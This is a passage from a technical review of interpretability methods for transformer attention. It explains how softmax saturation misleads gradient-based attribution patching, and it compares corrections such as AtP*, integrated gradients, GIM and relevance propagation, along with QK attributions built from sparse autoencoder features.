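According to the paper, the thresholds were chosen only to yield a countable set of instances to plot, and the count is hard to interpret without a total. A model with 500 heads computes 50,000 sets of attention weights on a prompt of 100 tokens, so 1,200 cases would be a small share. But the search covered only the most influential weights, where a misleading gradient matters most. It is fair to conclude that self-repair is routine, but the count does not establish what fraction of important scores self-repair hides.

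For the selected cases, Edin and colleagues also removed the two largest scores, separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. The way they picked the cases almost guarantees this result algebraically, but the experiment does confirm that the larger joint effect persists in a whole model, where later layers could have compensated for the joint removal.

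### A small slope and an important choice

A near-zero gradient accurately describes the effect of small changes. At a gap of 8, widening the gap by 0.1 raises the weight on "Mary" by 0.00003, which matches the slope. It is a mistake to treat the gradient as a measure of importance, because importance depends on what would happen if the source were absent or different.

For moderately large changes, the small slope can still lead to the right conclusion. If a head has a gap of 8, the gap must shrink by almost 6 before the weight on "Mary" drops to 0.9. Removing a feature that contributes 3 units to that gap lowers the weight by only 0.006. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.001, which is six times too small, but a researcher would ignore the feature given either number. The estimate becomes seriously misleading only when the change is comparable in size to the gap.

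This defence has a limit, because several features can create a large gap together. Suppose the gap would be $-2$ without four features that each add 2.5 to it. Removing any one of them lowers the weight on "Mary" by 0.004, so the four individual effects add up to 0.015, but removing all four lowers it by 0.88. Patching the features one at a time would therefore show almost no effect, just like the gradient, even though the four features together determine which name the head copies. Saturation thus produces the same kind of redundancy among the parts of one score that self-repair produces among several keys, and more accurate estimates of the individual effects would not reveal it.

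If a source reaches a target only through a choice between two keys, and that choice is always saturated, the source can pass on at most one bit of information about which key wins. Small variations in the source are lost, so a near-zero gradient is correct almost everywhere. But that bit may decide the answer, as in the running example, where it is the difference between "Mary" and "John".

### How often heads saturate

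How much saturation matters depends on how often trained heads reach it, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that they often do. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) analysed a simplified head whose scores and values can vary freely during training. They proved that under a logistic loss, the kind used to train classifiers, the attention weights converge to 1 on a single key and 0 on the rest, even though many spread-out patterns would fit the data equally well. A key that starts out slightly more useful gains weight, so training improves its value faster, which raises its weight further. Under a squared-error loss, this process usually stops partway.

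The proof relies on simplifications that real transformers do not satisfy, and it covers the limit of endless training. Varre and colleagues therefore also compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, in which the weights need not sum to one. On average, heads in the softmax model gave a markedly larger share of their attention to their top key.

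Most other measurements concern attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token frequently receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. These heads are not necessarily saturated, because the largest weight in a head need not be close to 1. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the first token receives an average of nearly 0.5 of the attention in an unmodified model at 160 tokens, about 80 times an even split. An average of 0.5 could mean that every head gives the first token a weight of 0.5, where the softmax is most responsive, or that half the heads give it a weight near 1 and half near 0, where the softmax hardly responds.

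Fewer heads meet stricter cut-offs. According to *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), only a small fraction of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average over ordinary web text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with prompts of about 3,000 tokens, practically none do. One suggested explanation is the length of the prompts, which fits the arithmetic above for heads with many keys. Even 0.8 is a weak criterion for saturation, since the slope at that weight is 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum. A slope below 0.01 requires a weight of about 0.99. However, a head whose average weight is lower can still saturate completely at individual queries.

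Heads can also concentrate their attention on tokens other than sinks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows four heads of Gemma-3-4B on MMLU questions. One fixes on the first token, another attends almost only to the current token, and a head in an early layer spreads its attention broadly. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that the number of saturated heads was higher on passages a model had memorised than on passages it had not, by 1.40 times in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 times in GPT-2-XL. Gradients through attention scores may therefore be least reliable for studying how a model recites its training data.

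Gradient attribution can score a saturated head correctly. A common explanation of sinks is that a head attends to the first token when it has nothing useful to copy. A score of zero for the head's queries and keys is correct if the head is idle on both the clean and the reference prompt, but wrong if it is idle on only one. Varre and colleagues cite earlier work that found heads that attend to a sink for some types of text but not for others.

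### The dispute over practical importance

Researchers disagree about how much saturation matters. Some report that gradient attributions nearly match the effects of removing components one at a time, especially when they average the gradient over a path of intermediate activations. They think this agreement is why so many people moved from ACDC to edge attribution patching. Others expect plain gradients to fail wherever a softmax is saturated, which they find particularly unfortunate because a saturated choice is often one the model has learned to make reliably. An analysis that overlooks such choices would leave out some of the most important structure in the network. These sceptics do not know how often the problem arises in current language models, and they suspect that a lot of interpretability work is possible where the linear approximation holds. Those who defend gradients draw partly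 on experience with toy tasks.

The published evidence is mixed. Nanda's estimates for queries and keys matched real patching well on GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues found that uncorrected attribution patching missed some important nodes but still located others with less compute than any of the other fast methods they tried, and that their corrected version missed only a small minority. But Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) concluded in *EAP-GP* that existing gradient-based methods for finding circuits suffer from either zero gradients or saturation. When they chose a path that avoids the saturated regions, their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully, by up to 17.7%.

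Zhang and Wang made the broadest comparison of estimates with real patching, covering 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. Kendall rank correlations (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. These figures are well short of "almost identical", but they do not settle the argument about saturation, because Zhang and Wang patched head outputs and MLP components, not queries or keys. They attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patch, which contains the softmaxes of all later heads and every other later nonlinearity, but their measurements do not separate the softmaxes' contribution from that of the other nonlinearities.

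Their results also suggest why both sides can be reporting their experience accurately. When GPT-2 completed the "Mary" sentence, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads, which most users would call close agreement. But one head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by attribution patching, which put its effect at less than a quarter of its true value.

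## Corrections to the gradient that still work on one prompt at a time

The gradient at one point can badly misjudge a large change in attention, so several methods correct it. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly, integrated gradients averages the gradient over a path, Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass, and some relevance methods leave the attention weights out of the backward pass. The patch that moves the gap from 8 to $-2$ is a convenient test of these corrections because it lowers the weight on "Mary" by 0.88, while the plain gradient predicts a drop of 0.003.

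### Recomputing the softmax

On the Barcelona prompt, Kramár and colleagues tried the QK fix, which computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient for the steps after it. This is one of two changes that turn attribution patching into their method AtP\*.

For a patched query, let $a_k$ be the clean weight on key $k$, $a_k^{\text{patch}}$ the weight after the patch, and $g_k = \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial a_k$ the gradient on the clean prompt. The corrected estimate is

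$$\hat{I}_{Q} = \sum_k \big(a_k^{\text{patch}} - a_k\big)\, g_k$$

In the two-key head, $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 0$, so the estimate is $0.119 - 0.9997 = -0.88$. This is exact because the toy metric is linear in the attention weights. In a real model, the estimate still includes any error from the tangent approximation in later layers.

Getting the patched weights for every query is cheap. It takes one extra attention computation, with queries from the reference prompt and keys from the clean one. Keys are harder, because each patched key changes the attention of every later query. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, recomputing all the weights separately for each key takes on the order of $T^3$ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by noticing that a change in one score leaves the other keys' weights in the same proportions to each other. If the patch changes the score of key $j$ by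 $\Delta s_j$, its new weight is

$$a_j^{\text{patch}} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j} + \Delta s_j\right)$$

and the effect through one query is

$$\hat{I}_{K} = \frac{a_j^{\text{patch}} - a_j}{1 - a_j}\,\big(g_j - \bar{g}\big), \qquad \bar{g} = \sum_k a_k g_k$$

The full estimate for the key is the sum of this quantity over all the queries that can attend to it. Correcting both queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

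The plain gradient gives $\Delta s_j\, a_j\, (g_j - \bar{g})$ for the same patch, so the two estimates differ only in the factor that multiplies $g_j - \bar{g}$. In a saturated head $g_j - \bar{g}$ is very small, but the fix divides it by $1 - a_j$, which is similarly small, so the two cancel.

The fix does not correct for self-repair when a single key is patched. If two leading keys share the weight and have the same $g$, then $g_j - \bar{g}$ is again close to zero but $1 - a_j$ is not, so the corrected estimate for either key stays near zero, as does the effect measured by real patching. The fix does help when the query is patched, which changes both scores at once. In the earlier example with scores of 10, 10 and 0, the query formula recovers nearly the whole drop of 1.0.

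Kramár and colleagues measured how much compute the fix saved by counting the forward passes needed to make the estimates and then patch nodes in ranked order until they had found all those with the largest true effects. They present the results as compute curves and rank plots, without a single summary figure. The fix helped on the Barcelona prompt and on a set of 120 prompt pairs built from the "Mary" task with six names. For attention nodes on such a set, they recommend the fix without their other change. They judged the estimates by rank, so their results don't show how accurate the corrected sizes are.

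For circuits, the fix's main limitation is that it recomputes only the softmax immediately after a patched query or key. If the patched node is a head five layers earlier whose output helps form that key, its estimate still uses the slope of the saturated softmax. Kramár and colleagues outline an extension to edges that would help when an edge ends at a query or key, but it would still linearise any later softmax on the way to the output.

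### Cancellation, a different failure

The other change in AtP\* deals with nodes that the gradient misses because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a problem separate from saturation. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is $-0.90$, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving $-0.99$, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

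GradDrop disturbs the cancellation. For each of the $L$ layers in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer to zero and recomputes the estimate $\hat{I}_\ell$, and then it averages the absolute values:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero. If the example has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them, one estimate is 1.00, nine are 0.01 and one is zero. Dividing their sum by 10 gives an average of about 0.11, which is high enough for the node to get a real patch. This average isn't an estimate of the total effect, and it is close to 0.10 here only by coincidence.

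GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results. Among MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, it corrected three large misses. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected when direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that miss, it must have been between two indirect paths. Which nodes have cancelling effects depends heavily on the prompt pair, and averaging over many pairs removes much of GradDrop's benefit.

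Neither change guarantees that nothing is missed, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random subsets of nodes and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given node. A one-sided test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any node outside the top of the ranking. The test assumes that effects roughly add up. This assumption fails when two keys are redundant, which is when a researcher would most want to be warned about missed nodes.

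### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients takes the slope at many points between the two states instead of at one end. Let $f$ be the metric as a function of a head's scores, and let $s$ and $s'$ be the scores before and after the change. Moving along the straight line between them and applying the chain rule gives

$$f(s') - f(s) = \int_0^1 (s' - s)^{\top}\, \nabla f\big(s + \alpha (s' - s)\big)\, d\alpha$$

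This is an identity, so it holds even under saturation. In the two-key head only the gap $d$ matters, and integrating $\sigma'(d)$ from 8 to $-2$ gives $\sigma(-2) - \sigma(8) = -0.88$.

In practice the integral becomes a sum over a few points. Five evenly spaced gaps between 8 and $-2$ have these slopes:

| Gap | 8 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 | $-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.235 | 0.105 |

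Applying the trapezoid rule to them gives a drop of 0.84, an error of about 4%. Five points are enough here because the steep part of the curve is wide compared with the spacing, but they may not be enough on a longer path. Between gaps of 35 and $-5$, the true drop is 0.99, but the five points miss the steepest part and the rule gives 0.10. Between 30 and $-10$, one point lands on the steepest spot and the rule gives 2.5. Each extra point requires another forward and backward pass.

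Integrated gradients helps more when several sources build the gap together. In the earlier example, four features each add 2.5 to a gap that would otherwise be $-2$, and removing them one at a time gave effects of 0.004 each. Integrated gradients shrinks all four together along the straight path. The average slope along that path is 0.088 per unit of score, so each feature receives $2.5 \times 0.088 = 0.22$, and the four shares add up to the full effect of 0.88. It therefore credits features to which a gradient or a single patch would assign almost no effect.

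That credit depends on the baseline, which is the state at the far end of the path, and on the path itself. If the reference prompt lacks only one of the four features, the path stops at a gap of 5.5 and that feature gets 0.004 instead of 0.22. A path that removes the features one after another ends at the same baseline as the straight line, but it assigns them 0.004, 0.04, 0.33 and 0.50 in order of removal, even though they are identical. The straight line treats identical features equally, which is a good reason to prefer it, but nothing in the model requires that path. EAP-GP instead chooses a path that avoids the saturated regions.

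Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching, or EAP, and the result is known as EAP-IG. It keeps the difference in the source's activation and replaces the single gradient with an average over $m$ points on the path:

$$\hat{I}(u \to t) = \big(u(x_{\text{ref}}) - u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_t}\right|_{\alpha_k}$$

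One version of integrated gradients blends the input embeddings of the two prompts, and another blends intermediate activations. With blended inputs, the attributions are guaranteed to sum to the change in output for the embeddings but not for edges deep in the network, because internal activations don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do. A blend halfway between "Mary" and "John" is also not the embedding of any token, so some of the averaged gradients come from states that don't occur when the model processes text. Integrated gradients can also be slow, taking around half a day per dataset on an A100 GPU in the circuit experiments of Edin and colleagues.

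*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) directly applies the derivation for one softmax. Its method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends strongly to one token and looks for the earlier components responsible. It splits the query's whole row of scores into contributions that add up exactly, ranks them by integrated gradients on the attention weight, and removes them from the top down, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would remove all four features in the example above, since the weight is still 0.62 after three.

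An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax. On the "Mary" task in Gemma-2 2B, it produced circuits with 7,086 edges on average, compared with 215 for ACC++. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 639 and 154. Franco and colleagues also made the candidate contributions finer in the same revision, so the smaller circuits can't be attributed entirely to the change in how the softmax is handled.

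### A gentler backward pass

GIM (gradient interaction modifications), a method from Edin and colleagues, changes backpropagation in three places and leaves the forward pass and the attribution formula unchanged. It takes about as much compute as plain EAP, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

The first change addresses self-repair. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights as $\mathrm{softmax}(s/T)$ with a temperature $T$ of 2, which makes them flatter, and takes the softmax derivative at those weights. For two keys, a gap of 8 then counts as a gap of 4. The slope $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.0003 to 0.018, and the predicted drop for the patch to $-2$ rises from 0.003 to 0.18. (The new prediction is half that if the implementation keeps the factor $1/T$ from the derivative.) The key now shows up in a ranking, but the estimate is still about five times too small.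 A gap of 20 would count as 10, where the slope is again close to zero.

With scores of 10, 10 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the flatter weights give the third key a larger share, and the gradient for each leading score grows about 150-fold, to only 0.0017. Multiplying each gradient by its score's reduction of 20 and adding the results gives a predicted joint drop of 0.07, but the true drop is 1.0. Edin and colleagues found that the modified gradient tracked the joint effect of removing two scores better than the ordinary gradient did, though high temperatures made the results worse. They say they arrived at the technique by trial and error, and that it assumes every change moves all the interacting scores, which may not hold for some inputs and models.

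GIM also treats the scale in layer normalisation as a constant. Removing one component shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then enlarges what remains, which hides part of the removal's effect. Ameisen and colleagues also froze this scale in their graphs.

The remaining change halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: query and key, attention weight and value, and the two branches of a gated MLP. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3 with query weight 4 and key weight 5, which produces a score of $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives 360, because the product rule counts the input once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient brings the estimate back to 180.

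The halved gradient is exact here only because the input went to zero. If the reference input is 2 instead, the score falls to 80. The true change is then 100, while the ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one 60. In this example, halving helps only when the patch removes more than half of the original activation. Halving is also wrong for a component that feeds the query but not the key, because nothing was counted twice. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the correction an oversimplification.

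### What the benchmark measures

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. It compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks (the "Mary" task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the top of the ranking, replacing the activations on all other edges with those from a counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

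$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model. Two scores summarise $f$ over the proportion $k$ of edges kept:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, should be high. CMD, the circuit-model distance, should be close to zero.

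| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

Both corrections improve CPR substantially, and GIM had the highest average CPR of the methods that Edin and colleagues ran on all 11 combinations of model and task. On the "Mary" task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, plain EAP scored 0.26, slightly below a random ranking, while GIM scored 2.02. On CMD, GIM only matches EAP-IG-inputs, and plain EAP is only slightly worse than both.

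The two metrics disagree because CPR rises when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, while CMD penalises any difference from the model. A circuit that copied the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1. GIM's score of 2.13 means that its circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does, which happens when a method keeps the edges that support the answer and leaves out those that oppose it. For CMD, the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score, which discards the sign that seems to give GIM its advantage. Edin and colleagues think this is a flaw, because a method that correctly detects opposing edges then adds them to its circuits early and scores worse. Their objection is fair if the aim is to find what supports an answer, but CMD is better suited to judging whether a circuit behaves like the model, and on CMD the corrections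 helped little on average.

The benchmark also tests the estimates only indirectly. In the available results, real patching of each edge scored a CPR of 2.30 on the "Mary" task in GPT-2, slightly above GIM's 2.24, but only 1.21 in Qwen, well below GIM. A gradient method can't beat real patching by approximating it more closely, so GIM must be ranking edges by something else, perhaps the joint effects it is designed to capture. In addition, $k$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, so four-fifths of the range consists of circuits that keep more than 20% of all edges, which few researchers would consider small enough to be an explanation.

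The benchmark scores do not separate the effects of the three changes. Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time in a task that needs less compute, scoring input tokens by their influence on a classification. Their measure, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in the output as the highest-scored tokens are removed. Averaged over five models and six datasets, comprehensiveness falls by 0.30 without the halving, by 0.12 without the freezing of layer normalisation, and by 0.01 without the temperature change. The effect of the temperature change varies. Removing it lowers comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50 for Qwen-2.5 3B on a hate-speech dataset, but raises it slightly in about a third of the cases.

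So most of GIM's advantage on that task comes from the two changes that don't address saturated attention. It is less clear whether the same holds for circuits. A token's score sums every path to the output, including those through the values, which saturation doesn't affect. But a circuit has separate edges into queries and keys, where a flatter softmax should help most. Edin and colleagues expect the ablation results to carry over to circuits but did not test this.

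### Holding the attention weights constant

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score backwards among the inputs of each layer, keeping the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. Attention multiplies weights by values, and variants of the method differ in how they split the relevance of a product. AttnLRP gives half to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax using a first-order approximation. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values.

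You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared both with leave-one-out, which masks a single token and measures the change in the predicted logit. They used BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, on two sets of reviews with positive or negative labels. The numbers are correlations with the leave-one-out scores:

| Method | SST (single sentences) | IMDB (long reviews) |
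|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, constant attention | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | $-0.05$ | 0.00 |

On SST, ignoring the softmax worked much better than propagating through it, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. On IMDB, the two relevance methods were nearly tied, and neither agreed well with leave-one-out. The near-zero result for integrated gradients is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because integrated gradients moves all the tokens towards a baseline together, while leave-one-out removes them one at a time.

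The SST result does not show that saturation has been solved. You et al. attribute the problem at the softmax step partly to flat attention, where the scores are large but similar and the local slope misses what removing a token would do. In the saturated two-key head, with scores of 8 and 0, AttnLRP's rule still passes only about 0.001 of the output back to the score for "Mary". CP-LRP passes nothing back to that score. It fully credits the value copied from "Mary" but can't credit any feature for making the head attend there. Omitting the score term can work better than estimating it badly, as seems to have happened on short reviews, but explaining why a head attends to one name and not another requires that term.

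Another weakness of AttnLRP's equal split is that the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, it assigns 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. In both cases, removing any one of the three numbers changes the output by 24. You et al. built two small attention networks without a softmax that compute the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. GIM took its halving rule from AttnLRP, so by the same arithmetic its scores would also depend on the order. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this reordering, so the problem there is mainly that the rule is weakly justified.

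### One prompt pair at a time

None of these corrections makes an attribution valid beyond the prompts used to compute it. The QK fix gives $-0.88$ for a key that moves the gap from 8 to $-2$. If another reference prompt moves the gap only to 4, the fix gives $-0.018$ for the same key in the same clean prompt. Both values are exact for this head, but neither can be calculated from the other without knowing the other reference prompt's gap. Integrated gradients and GIM depend on the two prompts in the same way. Relevance propagation needs only one prompt, but it multiplies by that prompt's attention weights.

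When Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the "Mary" task, the circuits fell into distinct clusters. The clusters corresponded to the order of the two names in GPT-2 and to smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received systematically different information in different clusters. Across four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but those components often passed language-specific information to one another.

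Averaging attributions over many prompts can also hide nodes that matter on only a few of them. Kramár and colleagues saw a few nodes that had a real effect only when one particular name appeared. A corrected attribution would rank such a node highly on a prompt with that name. Averaged over all the names, its score is small and can't be distinguished from that of a node with a weak effect everywhere.

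## Explaining attention scores before the softmax

The corrections in the last section all repair, replace or avoid the gradient through the softmax. Another approach explains the attention score before the softmax is applied. This shows why a head attended where it did, which attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns leave out.

### A score as a sum over pairs of features

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the stream vector at the query position when the key's vector is held constant, and the other way round. For any two vectors $u$ and $v$, write

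$$B(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

so that the score is $s_{ij} = B(x_i, x_j)$. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream splits each vector into features, a constant bias $b$ and a reconstruction error $e$:

$$x_i = \sum_m z_m^{(i)} D_m + b + e_i$$

Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} z_m^{(i)} z_n^{(j)} B(D_m, D_n) + \sum_m z_m^{(i)} B(D_m, b) + \sum_n z_n^{(j)} B(b, D_n) + B(b,b) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

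where $\varepsilon_{ij} = B(e_i, x_j) + B(x_i - e_i, e_j)$ collects everything that involves an error. Each term of the double sum is a QK attribution, the share of the score due to one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. The identity is exact because it includes $\varepsilon_{ij}$, but a poor autoencoder can leave much of the score in that last term, where it explains nothing.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an early version of this split on a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in Othello. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write out the feature and bias terms and separate the two factors in each pair. The model and autoencoder weights fix the interaction matrix, whose entries are the strengths $B(D_m, D_n)$.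 The prompt determines which features are active, and so which terms are present and how large they are.

In a small example of the head that chooses between "Mary" and "John", the query position has a feature for "a name comes next" with activation 2 and a feature for "John has appeared twice" with activation 1. On the key side, a "first name" feature has activation 3 at both names, and a "John" feature has activation 2 at "John" and 0 at "Mary". The example leaves out the bias and error terms.

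| Query feature and key feature | Strength from weights | Term in score of "Mary" | Term in score of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name next, first name | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Name next, "John" | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| John twice, first name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| John twice, "John" | $-5$ | 0 | $-10$ |
| Total score | | 6 | $-2$ |

The gap is 8, so the weight on "Mary" is 0.9997. Deleting the $-10$ would change the gap to $-2$ and the weight to 0.119, a drop of 0.88 that the plain gradient estimates as 0.003. The QK attribution is $-10$ no matter how saturated the head is, because a key's score doesn't depend on any other key.

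Each term is credited to the pair of features as a whole, because the term disappears if either feature does. This avoids the double counting that GIM corrects by halving its gradients.

### Normalisation and position

Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before it reaches the query and key matrices. On a single prompt the scale is a known number, so a researcher can apply it to each feature's vector separately and the terms still add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues do this by linearising the normalisation layer. But the scale depends on everything else in the stream, so the same two features with the same activations can contribute different amounts to the score on another prompt.

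A researcher working from weights alone has no prompt from which to compute the scale, so Liu and Deng normalise each feature's decoder vector on its own. To see whether this distorts the ordering of features, they compared it with no normalisation in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B and found average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The rankings therefore hardly depend on which of the two approximations is used. The comparison doesn't measure how close either comes to the scale on real text, and they point out that doing so would require running the model.

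Rotary position embeddings change more. Many current models encode position by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on its place in the text, and the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The score is still bilinear, but each pair of features now has a different strength at each distance. Franco and colleagues showed that one can apply the rotation to the stream vectors beforehand and keep a single QK matrix per head, provided that the query and key matrices have full rank, as they did in the models studied. This is a convenience for anyone analysing the matrix. The dependence on distance is still there, and has only moved into the vectors.

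The effect of position on attention scores is easiest to isolate in the first layer of GPT-2, where the input is a token embedding plus a position embedding. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) splits the scores in this layer into token, position and mixed terms without running the model, and uses these terms to explain why the layer's heads favour nearby tokens.

### Head loadings

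A list of QK attributions explains one head's score for one pair of positions. A large model has far too many heads and positions for anyone to read all the lists, so Kamath and colleagues first ask which heads carried a given edge of the attribution graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$\ell_h = z_s\, z_t\, \big(D_t^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h} D_s\big)\, a^{h}(p_t, p_s)$$

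where $a^h(p_t, p_s)$ is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The sum over heads is the part of the edge that runs through attention. The formula uses the target's decoder vector because the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, unlike that of a transcoder, is only a tool for reading off activations and does not stand in for any part of the model.

The formula works only if no edge passes through a chain of heads, so the July graphs cut every path at every layer. Without the cuts, a route could pass through any one of the $H$ heads in each attention layer or skip that layer, which gives $(H+1)^L$ routes across $L$ layers. With GPT-2 small's 12 heads per layer and five layers in between, that is more than 370,000 routes. Even with the cuts, several heads in the same layer can share an edge.

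The researcher then picks the heads with the largest loadings and reads their QK attributions. This finds heads that attended to the source, but it misses any head that would have carried the edge if something had not suppressed its attention, since that head's loading is close to zero.

### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, which means repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The earlier attribution graph for this prompt had a strong edge directly from the "Sally" token to the output. That edge explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally".

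Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges into the "say Sally" features on the second "Aunt". According to the QK attributions, these heads combine two heuristics, attending to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. The second heuristic requires the "Sally" token to contain the information that it is an aunt's name. Other heads put that information there by attending from "Sally" to the token before it. The attention scores of those other heads came mainly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

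To test the first part of this account, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the attention score computation of heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The information available for copying stayed the same, so any effect on these heads had to come from where they attended. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence that the heads use the feature, but weaker evidence about any particular feature pair, because removing a key-side feature deletes its terms with every query-side feature at once.

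The researchers suspect they had to steer so many heads because when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They did not examine the role of position, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", two separate interactions appeared. A "Mary" feature on the query side paired with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and the aunt-or-uncle features paired with each other. The cross terms were weak, so the table of attributions has a rank of at least 2, and a single matched pair of directions can't reproduce the pattern. A head's interaction matrix can have a rank of at most $d_h$, however many features there are. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive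 Covariances* (2026) describes a way to estimate such ranks without an autoencoder, from covariances between queries and keys that differ in only one feature. The method recovered the correct ranks on a task built from known features.

Bias terms also contributed to the attention scores. In the "Mary Sue" case, the query-side bias paired with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query contains. On a multiple-choice question, the query-side bias paired with "correct answer" features.

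### Concordance and discordance heads

When told to answer yes or no, Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of that.

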